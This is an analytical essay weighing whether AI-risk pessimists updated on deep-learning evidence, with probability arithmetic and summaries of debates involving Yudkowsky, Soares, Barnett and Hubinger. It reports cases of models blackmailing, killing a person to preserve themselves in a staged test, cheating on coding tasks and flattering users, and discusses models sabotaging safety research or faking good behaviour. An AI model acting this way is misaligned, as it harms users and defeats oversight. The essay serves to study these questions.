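He meant that MIRI had lost a bet about which methods would succeed, which he distinguished from a bet about which methods are safe. The distinction is fair, because someone can be wrong about which method will succeed and still be right that the successful one is dangerous. MIRI would have lost the second bet too if it had predicted that deep networks would be too opaque to align and they had proved easy to align. Bensinger asked the critic to describe a path to a good outcome with the methods of 2021.

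His account of the odds should be treated with more caution, because he gave it in 2021, after the attempt had gone badly. In 2018 MIRI had announced that it was looking for new foundations for AI, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go", as an alternative to gradient descent. In December 2020 Soares reported limited progress and said senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach. People who have watched a project struggle tend to remember having doubted it. But researchers often work on projects they expect to fail, and there is no evidence that anyone at MIRI gave this one better than even odds.

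Yudkowsky and Bensinger both thought intelligence could be understood. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* recalls that stars, chemistry and life all seemed mysterious until scientists explained them, and that the work then became much easier. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, in the online supplement to the 2025 book, makes the same case but acknowledges that solving such puzzles sometimes takes centuries. Both also thought people could align even deep networks if they had enough time.

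### Earlier levels of pessimism

The biggest change in Yudkowsky's view of AI came long before deep learning. By MIRI's account, its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI turned to the alignment problem around 2003. This reversal came from an argument that intelligence does not guarantee morality, and had nothing to do with neural networks.

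After that, pessimists were gloomy but rarely gave numerical estimates. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan's interview from the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky describes his ideal research programme as a Manhattan Project on an island, with pay matching the top hedge funds, where people could study AGI without publishing anything that hastened it. Even then, he said, they would face an unknown deadline and he "wouldn't feel relaxed". He saw roughly zero hope of the project happening. These remarks are consistent with an estimate of catastrophe anywhere from 50% to 99%.

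Bensinger provides the only direct comparison across time. He wrote the list in his essay in 2018, for friends he thought were too pessimistic. He told them that Soares, Yudkowsky and other MIRI researchers thought alignment was "doable" and would drop their approach if its chances seemed too low. He also drew some hope from thinking of AGI as software whose makers determine its properties and could shape it however they liked if they could work out how to write it as code. Gradient descent makes that hope much harder to sustain.

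When Bensinger published the list in December 2021, he said he was "quantitatively a bit more pessimistic" than in 2018. One person's small change over three years cannot show what deep learning contributed, especially since the change has at least two possible causes. GPT-3 came out in that period, so if deep learning's progress had been a major new cause of alarm, his view should have reflected it, though he had already seen AlphaGo by 2018. MIRI's own research had also disappointed its leaders since 2018, and he named their good opinion of that research as a point he would now remove.

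Yudkowsky's and Soares's later estimates are much more pessimistic, but there are no earlier figures from either man to show how much their estimates changed.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essays are consistent with either a small or a large update. Two readers could accept everything he wrote that year, think AGI is equally likely to come from insight or from piling up experiments, and put the risk of catastrophe at 99% if it comes from experiments. They could also agree that AGI built through insight leads to catastrophe unless a careful project builds it first and gets its goal right.

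| | Hopeful reader | Gloomy reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a careful project is first, given insight | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a careful project then succeeds | 60% | 50% |
| Risk if AGI comes from insight | 52% | 90% |
| Overall risk before deep learning | 75.5% | 94.5% |
| Overall risk once AGI will clearly come from experiments | 99% | 99% |

Deep learning raises the hopeful reader's estimate by 23.5 points and the gloomy reader's by 4.5. MIRI's plan to build the AI itself fits the hopeful reader somewhat better, while Bensinger's recollection that the bet would probably fail fits the gloomy one better. In 2008, both readers would have considered deep learning's success bad news, so Yudkowsky can fairly claim that opaque AI alarmed him before it won, but he cannot use the same essays to show that its success is why his estimate is now so high.

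## Whether reassuring evidence has lowered anyone's alarm

Deep learning has also produced evidence that looks reassuring. Language models usually follow instructions in the sense people intend and give sensible answers to everyday moral questions, and most of them behave well in ordinary use. Under the rule of fair updating, anyone who would have become more worried if models had failed in these ways should now be at least slightly less worried. Pessimists can avoid this conclusion only if they expected the success all along or can argue that it was equally likely whether or not AI ends in catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares have made both claims.

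### Models that understand what people mean

In an older essay, Yudkowsky imagined someone using a wish-granting machine to rescue their mother from a building. The person wishes for her to be further from the building's centre, and the machine throws her out. Soares made a similar point in a 2017 talk with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as a fictional portrayal of AI.

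GPT-4 rarely makes mistakes of this kind. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who now helps run Mechanize, argued that this should have made MIRI more hopeful. His argument depends on keeping three tasks apart:

- understanding, in which an AI forms an accurate picture of what people value;
- specification, in which people obtain a function they can consult to learn how good or bad any outcome is;
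- caring, in which an AI wants to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett agreed that MIRI never expected AI to have trouble understanding human values and had always expected it to be hard to make AI care about them. His claim was about specifying those values in a form developers could use. An AI's understanding alone doesn't give developers such a specification, because the AI might lie about people's values or say nothing. But GPT-4 answers questions about them, and Barnett thought its judgment of which outcomes are good was close to an average person's. He expected developers to be able to ask a later model about any outcome and use its answers as the specification, though they would still have to make a powerful system care about it.

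He had good evidence that MIRI once expected trouble with specification. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In the 2017 talk, he distinguished choosing an objective from making a system pursue it, and indicated that MIRI was concerned with both.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting something into the AI's preferences, and the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get in. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need bearings, but better ones should not make anyone much more hopeful about building it. He admitted that MIRI had not expected GPT-4, and said this was why its older essays did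 not spell out the difference between predicting and preferring at every step.

Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was attacking, and he was right that Yudkowsky's reply mostly missed his point about specification. Another reader restated the disagreement in terms Barnett accepted. Human values are complicated, so a full description of them would be long, and an AI would be very unlikely to arrive at it by chance. But developers can now replace that description with a very short instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. A commenter on MIRI's side replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask a stranger is just as short, and nobody thinks it helps with alignment.

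Critics of the phone comparison pointed out that a stranger is slower than a superintelligence and knows little about the decision the superintelligence faces, whereas developers could build a language model into the system. This would help, but only if the rest of the system does what the model recommends, so the problem of getting the system to care remains.

Soares tried harder to find out what Barnett meant. He argued that a model could answer moral questions as well as a person and still have a slightly wrong representation of how people reflect on their values. If a superintelligence optimised for that representation, he expected the slight error to change the outcome greatly. He also considered choosing what to optimise less than a fifth of the whole problem.

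### How large an update Barnett's argument supports

Suppose survival requires people to specify a good goal and then to make the AI care about it. A pessimist gives the first step a 30% chance and the second a 5% chance, so survival has a 1.5% chance. After seeing GPT-4, the pessimist raises the first figure to 90%. The chance of survival triples to 4.5%, but the chance of catastrophe only falls from 98.5% to 95.5%. Barnett could be right that MIRI should have updated its views, even if doing so would have left its researchers almost as worried as before.

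The update should be zero only if there is no chance of making an AI care, just as there is no chance of building a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment with enough time and retries, so the comparison exaggerates his own position. His other defence is that he always expected a superintelligence to predict people well. That justifies not updating on evidence that AI understands people, but it doesn't address specification.

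One commenter gave a more technical reason to stay worried. Suppose training favours simple goals, and each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that the AI learns it. If a good goal takes 40 bits and a harmful one takes 30, the harmful one is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. A model that understands the world better already has most of the necessary concepts, so it might need only 20 and 10 bits for the same goals, but the harmful one would still be about 1,000 times as likely. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured real ones, so the argument shows only that better understanding need not help. The same commenter thought the success of language models justified one change of view. Merely predicting text may be a much easier goal for training to instil than human values, which would be good news if it is also easier to instil than a deceptive goal.

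Bensinger came closest to reporting an update. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early, for instance before it could match people in science, and that this changed some of their models of AI. He denied that it made alignment look easy, because MIRI had never based its pessimism on AI being bad at language. Another participant on MIRI's side recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. The prediction was correct, but it came more than a year after GPT-3's release, so it is weak evidence of what MIRI expected in the 2000s. Neither reported a lower probability of catastrophe.

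### Good behaviour in ordinary use

An AI can understand people's values and ignore them, so its behaviour might seem better evidence than its answers. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 could be faking its ethics, but finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other learned properties do. He adds that this does not immediately imply that smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align. Barnett and colleagues argue more strongly in their 2025 essay that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, often after giving them new tools, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

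Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers trained them repeatedly until they said friendly things. They argue that friendly talk therefore reveals little about a model's internal state, and that many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would justify suspecting anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to work might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence of a plot.

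The cookie example works because people know a lot about their colleagues. Suppose one colleague in a million is a poisoner, and poisoners are as likely as generous people to bring cookies. Then the probability that a colleague who brings cookies is a poisoner is still one in a million. Likewise, someone who starts out 90% sure that an AI has dangerous goals should still be 90% sure after watching it behave nicely, if dangerous and safe AIs are equally likely to do so. The example therefore doesn't refute the pessimists' starting figure, but it does mean they need support for it other than the models' good behaviour. Barnett and colleagues think the analogy with evolution provides very little support.

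Weak AI systems are bad at deception, so if early chatbots had had hostile plans, some would probably have revealed them. Years of mostly friendly use are therefore modest evidence that they had none. Pessimists and their critics disagree mainly about what this implies for later, more capable systems.

### Six failures and the "alien drives" theory

Yudkowsky and Soares do treat some behaviour of current models as evidence. In the online supplement to their book, they argue that AIs steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. They offer six kinds of case:

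- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, was wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
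- Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this behaviour looks just like what a theory of alien drives predicts, and quite unlike what people should see if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory of human drives fits every example better, since even Hitler was human. They add that such behaviour is rare. They also argue that because Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent, the two should not object to a superintelligent AI that is morally similar to a person.

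The six cases are decent evidence against the view that making AIs nice is easy, but poor evidence that their drives are alien rather than human, and the critics have the better argument on that point. But human drives would not make a superintelligence safe. Commenting on the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader called the dispute over alien preferences a red herring, since a single superintelligent person with selfish aims could also cause a disaster.

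Pessimists can give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour, up to a point, because a dangerous AI has reasons to act friendly, whereas a safe one has few reasons to blackmail anyone. Suppose striking failures turn up in a given year with probability 0.3 if models have dangerous drives and 0.1 if they don't. A year with a failure then multiplies the odds on dangerous drives by 3, and a year without one multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, so a good year should still lower alarm, though by less than a bad year raises it. One reader who found parts of the critics' essay reasonable was still "pretty sure" that Yudkowsky and Soares would think the same if none of the six cases had occurred. If that is right, the cases cannot have raised their estimate and serve only as illustrations.

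### The charge of explaining only afterwards

Barnett and colleagues make a broader charge in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict language models, or that developers would easily get AI with today's command of language to behave in a friendly way. When evidence seemed to go against their theory, they said the theory had always allowed for it. Barnett and colleagues don't claim to know whether the two men reinterpreted their old statements or had made them too vague to be proved wrong. Either way, they say, the theory explains data after the fact and never makes clear predictions. They ask only for some testable prediction about systems that come before a hostile superintelligence.

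Barnett had already raised this in response to MIRI's communications strategy. He put the chance of doom this century below 20%, and understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. He thought anyone whose model of reality supports such a sweeping claim should be able to use it to predict something unusual about the years before doom. Yudkowsky answers such complaints by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them, which Barnett called a cop-out.

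Yudkowsky's principle is sometimes true. A chess player can be sure of losing to Stockfish without foreseeing any of its moves. Nobody can predict the minute in which a radioactive atom with a one-minute half-life will decay, but its chance of surviving an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. People guessed from watching birds that humans could build flying machines, long before anyone knew what the machines would look like.

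But these examples also support the critics. Anyone who knows the atom's half-life can predict that about half of a large sample will have decayed after one minute, and can check that prediction. Stockfish's reputation comes from games it has already won. One critic argued that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth should be able to say where in the sky it will appear before impact, even without knowing its colour. The birds support only the claim that flight is possible, and Barnett does not deny that superintelligence is possible or that it could be dangerous. A theory about superintelligence may well predict little about chatbots. In that case, the success of chatbots cannot confirm the theory, and its very high probability of doom needs other evidence.

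### Rival theories with the same predictions

A defender of the pessimists replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. He compared AI to a fire in a room with a dog in it. Someone who says the dog will burn has correctly predicted that the room would get hotter and brighter, while anyone who thought the fire would go out was wrong. But that evidence can't settle a disagreement with someone who also expects a bigger fire and thinks the dog will somehow live. Neither of those two can refute the other until the end, so he argued that it is unfair to call only one of them unfalsifiable. He thought pessimists had already made successful predictions against people who believed AGI was impossible in their lifetimes.

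Other participants objected that the relation need not be symmetric. A theory that allows the sky to be any colour can never be wrong about the sky, but it can still lose ground to a theory that predicts blue and could have been wrong. If the vague theory gives blue a probability of 0.5 and the definite one gives it 1, a blue sky doubles the odds of the definite theory relative to the vague one.

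If two theories give the same probabilities to everything people can observe before superintelligence, the defender is right that no evidence from that period can favour either. Both sides then have to rely on arguments and starting assumptions. This lack of evidence supports neither confidence near 95% nor a confident dismissal. The pessimists' early predictions about powerful AI are also weak evidence for their view because, as a critic observed, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made similar ones without MIRI's theory of doom.

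One commenter also objected that MIRI seems to have grown more confident over the years, so it must have seen evidence that was more likely if its theory was true. It could then also have seen evidence against the theory, which was therefore testable all along. Pessimists who say that deep learning raised their alarm cannot also say that no evidence before superintelligence bears on the question. They can say that they learned about the design of AI and its timing, but can learn little about strong models from the behaviour of weak ones. That position is consistent, but it commits them to treating readable networks, goals that reliably generalise, or a long delay as good news.

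### Safety on the first dangerous system

Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate reason for discounting good behaviour, which is that all of it comes from AI too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. In their book, they distinguish this period from a later one when AI could do so if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only in the earlier period, but those methods have to work on the first try in the later one.

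Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. Microsoft, they say, falls in between, because nobody could easily shut it down but it cannot easily take over the world. AIs may spend a long time at such intermediate levels, where people can observe problems and correct them. They compare this to using genetic engineering to make humans smarter over many generations, which people would have more than one try at making safe. They also say language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI found problems in use and fixed them in successive versions.

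The book's supplement argues that slow progress offers little reassurance, because unfriendly dragons will roast the people who enslave them once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether their rate of growth matters. A reader of the essay defended the pessimists better, arguing that developers keep finding unexpected misbehaviour in weak models, and that everyone would be in serious trouble if misbehaviour at this rate could kill people.

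Gradual progress doesn't remove the first point at which an AI could defeat humanity, but it does make the step up to that point smaller, and Yudkowsky has conceded that AI might spend a while at intermediate levels of capability. How reassuring this is depends on how closely the first system that could win resembles the one before it. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is encouraging about problems that users notice and complain about, but provides much less evidence about problems that a capable system has reason to hide.

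### Complaints about the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares had a chance to explain how deep learning had changed their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but two sympathetic critics thought they had revised it too little. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book more up to date and accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". She thought its biggest weakness was an inability to update on new evidence, a fault Yudkowsky himself had described as a young blogger.

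Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, also complained that the book's arguments had changed too little in response to deep learning. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said he had allowed for some simplification but was disappointed not to find the strongest version of the arguments. He also worried that readers would come away with a bad strategic picture. He still takes the danger seriously, and in the same exchange he put existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on the definition.

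*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply in defence of the book, calls Collier's review disappointing. It welcomes disputes over details such as the speed of neurons, and praises two other reviews for raising disagreements without losing track of the big picture. This is a reasonable preference about reviews, but it does not answer the complaint about updating. Sabien answers it more directly, replying to Collier that the choice of deep learning was never crucial to MIRI's view, but this reply makes deep learning a minor part of the case.

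Another defender said that the book is a deliberately short introduction for the general public. On this view, a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made a mistake, because no single book on such a controversial subject should make anyone that confident. This standard is sensible, and it means that critics who find the book thin have not refuted Yudkowsky and Soares. But the pair's own confidence must then rest on arguments they left out of the book.

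The same defender argued that an unconvincing case for a claim is no reason to disbelieve the claim. Someone who gives it a 1% chance and then hears a poor argument for it should stay near 1%. An opponent answered that when leading experts write a whole book and still offer little evidence, their failure counts against the claim. The opponent is right if a true claim of this kind would probably have good evidence behind it. The defender accepted this condition. He said it would be fair to criticise a theory of doom that had predicted every AI the size of Claude would be obviously sociopathic, but he did not think the pessimists' theory had done so.

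### Evan Hubinger's partial update

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, accepts much more of the reassuring evidence but is still very worried. In late 2025 he wrote that most current models are "pretty well aligned", despite some problems. He said that choosing whether to trust the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus or those of a median human would be a close call, but that he would probably pick Claude.

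He divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment, as he uses the term, is the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. He thinks developers have hardly faced it yet, because people can still read what a model did and judge it. Inner alignment is the problem of making models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. Developers have faced this problem only in an easy form, because the misaligned models found so far have mostly written down their bad reasoning or misbehaved openly in staged tests.

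Hubinger had listed three ways inner alignment might fail at the beginning of 2024, and he reported how his view of each had changed.

| Possible source of misalignment | What had happened by late 2025 | Effect on his concern |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a coherent hostile agent | Models remained predictors despite great increases in scale | Down from 5–10% to 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a misaligned character | It had happened, in forms that were easy to detect | Still concerned that more capable characters will hide better |
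| Training on long real-world tasks rewards seeking power | Developers had done little such training | Still his greatest concern |

The first row is a clear case of someone worried about AI lowering a probability after reassuring evidence. Hubinger and his co-authors had argued in early 2023 that training on prediction alone should yield a predictor, so he had a prediction on record. But he had never thought that most of the risk came from training on prediction alone, and the reduction barely changed his overall concern. For the last row, he used the example of a simulated vending business. If developers trained a model to make as much money as possible over a long period, they would be rewarding it for gathering resources and staying in operation. Reassuring behavior from models without such training is little evidence of how a model trained this way would behave.

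An optimistic researcher answered that several predictions of the older theory of doom had already failed. AI did not pass through the human range of intelligence in minutes, and it does not always look like a ruthless optimiser. They hoped that each aligned model could help people align a slightly stronger successor. Hubinger agreed that this is the main plan and has a reasonable chance of working, but he worried that a misaligned model would sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself. He also expected the gap between successive models to grow, because capabilities improve exponentially.

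That last claim depends on the units. If the length of task a model can complete goes from one hour to two, four and then eight, the gaps are one, two and four hours, but each is one doubling. A critic pointed this out and added that other capability measures had been rising in a straight line. Hubinger replied that AI revenue was also growing exponentially, but conceded that it was hard to translate any of these measures into the difficulty of oversight.

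Claude 3 Opus persuaded one worried researcher that present alignment works fairly well, but it did not persuade a committed pessimist who referred doubters to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The pessimist put the model's progress towards sharing what humans would want on reflection at "Not more than one millionth." This view rests on a theory about what the model would want if it had far more options, and the model's good conduct with few options does little to weaken the theory.

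### What would make pessimists less alarmed

Barnett asked Soares to name something people can do that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991, or removing all later writing influenced by the alignment community, and then asking the model what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next models to suggest an indirect answer, such as having the machine work out what humanity would want on reflection. If one did, he would take it as some evidence that it could think fairly deep and original thoughts.

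This prediction is concrete, but it is a strange test of whether to feel reassured. Soares himself said that a model could understand the benefits of the indirect approach without being a solution to the problem. A model that succeeded would have considerable insight, which a pessimist could just as well find alarming.

The commenter who made the phone comparison said GPT-4 would be a major reason for optimism if somebody found a specific way to use it to solve part of the alignment problem. Another participant said they would be convinced that an AI really cared about something if it were a faithful copy of a human brain, though no trained network comes close to that.

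Hubinger's conditions are the easiest to connect with ongoing research. If developers only had to train away problems they can readily detect, he would expect alignment to be about as hard as building a steam engine, and he would expect them to succeed. He thinks it may instead be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that there is little evidence so far to rule this out. He would be reassured by evidence that models behave well for the right reasons, including on work too complex for people to check and after training on long tasks. He is excited about interpretability, which could supply some of that evidence. He puts less trust in models' written reasoning, because a model might be able to sabotage research without writing anything down about it.

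Hubinger also wrote that some safety research is valuable because it produces evidence that the hard problems are real, which helps persuade others to invest in solving them. A commenter asked whether he meant evidence for or against the problems being real, since a good experiment could produce either.
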